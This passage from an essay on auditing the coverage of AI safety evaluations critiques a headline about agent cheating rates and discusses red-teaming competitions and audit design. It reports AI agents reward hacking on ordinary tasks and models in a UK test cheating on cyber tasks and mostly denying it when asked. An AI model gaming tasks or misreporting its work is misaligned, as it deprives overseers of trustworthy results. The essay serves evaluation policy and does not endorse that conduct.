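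GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. Among all 78 models, its rank could be anywhere from first to 59th, because the other 58 have no result. It would probably stay near the top, but a ranking of 20 models can't establish that.

The headline's second part has a clearer problem. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the most frequent reward hackers. But two closed models cheated even more often, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Open models may have done worst on average or on other benchmarks, but the headline would need to specify which.

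A supported version would read, "Across 20 AI models, agents cheated in 0.8 to 62.8 percent of runs on 25 ordinary tasks, and the two worst were closed models." This is longer and less exciting than the original headline, but a company choosing an agent could act on it without mistaking it for evidence about weapons, self-harm or bias. The result should be considered out of date when a model's next version appears. That may be soon, since Gray Swan's four newest reports cover models dated within a single week in November.

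The supported version also doesn't cover dangerous tasks. The headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That is a sensible reason to investigate a model that cheats often, but a low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks doesn't show that a model will behave well on dangerous ones. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a UK government test had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Those were earlier models, so their results can't establish how the newest ones would behave. An auditor would therefore leave cheating on cyber tasks as a separate cell for GPT-6.2 Astra.

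Gray Swan also runs public competitions to collect new attacks. In one in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8 percent of which succeeded. But Gaikwad distinguishes finding a new attack from finding a new harm, and an auditor would want to know whether participants could submit harms that weren't on Gray Swan's list.

### Objections to coverage audits

Audits can turn into paperwork. Yu and colleagues worry that companies could use severity scales and safety margins for "compliance theater", and the NIH researcher who guessed his enrolment targets shows how people treat a form that nobody checks. Random checks would help catch false claims. If a developer claims good evidence for 100 cells and 20 of those grades are false, an auditor who re-examines ten cells at random has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false grade. If only five are false, the chance falls to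 42 percent, so severe harms need more thorough checks. Regulators should also avoid punishing a developer just for admitting a gap, since that would encourage weak tests run only to fill a cell.

Critics can also say that no list of harms is neutral, so an audit only moves the argument from the score to the list. This is largely true, since a company could pick a short list and report excellent coverage. The remedy is to publish the list, calculate coverage with at least one other list, and show both results. If a system's evaluations cover 90 percent of the company's own list and 40 percent of a list written by patients' groups, readers can see what the two sides disagree about. The audit won't show which list is right, and people may never agree on that for contested harms such as political bias.

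Small developers have a stronger complaint, because a full audit could cost them more than building the product. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that thorough evaluation takes resources and could widen inequalities between research groups. Developers can scale down some of the work. METR's *pre frontier safety framework*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the most capable ones, lets them begin with low-cost evaluations. Gaikwad's language test took two hours on a laptop, and marking a cell "not tested" takes a few seconds.

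METR's template addresses catastrophic risk, but a model too weak to help with a biological weapon can still give a teenager harmful advice. A small company that sells a companion chatbot should not be exempt from testing for self-harm and emotional dependence. It could reasonably skip most weapons tests, especially if it uses another company's model and that company has published good results for the same version. It would still need to check that its own changes hadn't weakened the safeguards.

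Keeping severe harms on a separate list is meant to stop audits from spreading effort across hundreds of minor harms, which people who work on catastrophic risks may fear. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers' capability assessments as typically focused on weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated hacking and autonomous AI research. Few people can run those tests well, and they shouldn't spend their time documenting rude replies instead. Much of the other work also needs different people, such as Swahili speakers and clinicians. There would still be some competition for money and management's attention, and when a developer has to choose, the severe list should come first.

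Audits can also reveal possible gaps in testing for catastrophic risks. The matrix for Gray Swan's tracker prompts readers to ask whether anyone has tested Gemini 4 Hydrogen's safeguards against weapons requests, and the comparison with the EU's list prompts the same question about nuclear and radiological weapons. Someone reading only the published scores could easily miss both questions.

Publishing a list of untested cells could show attackers where to try first. This is a real danger for a cell such as help with nerve agents in a particular language, but a much smaller one for self-harm or bias, where the people at risk are mostly users who would benefit from the warning. An untested cell isn't necessarily weak, and attackers can find weaknesses without the list by trying many prompts, which ordinary users have no reason to do.

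Developers could publish most gaps in full and give the details of the dangerous ones only to a regulator or trusted auditor. Gray Swan already does something similar. It publishes scores but keeps its test items private, though its purpose is to keep them out of training data. To stop companies from withholding embarrassing gaps by calling them security risks, the auditor should approve each omission from the coverage matrix and publish the number of cells withheld. A reader who sees "12 cells withheld, all concerning weapons" learns less than from a full matrix, but knows not to treat those cells as tested.
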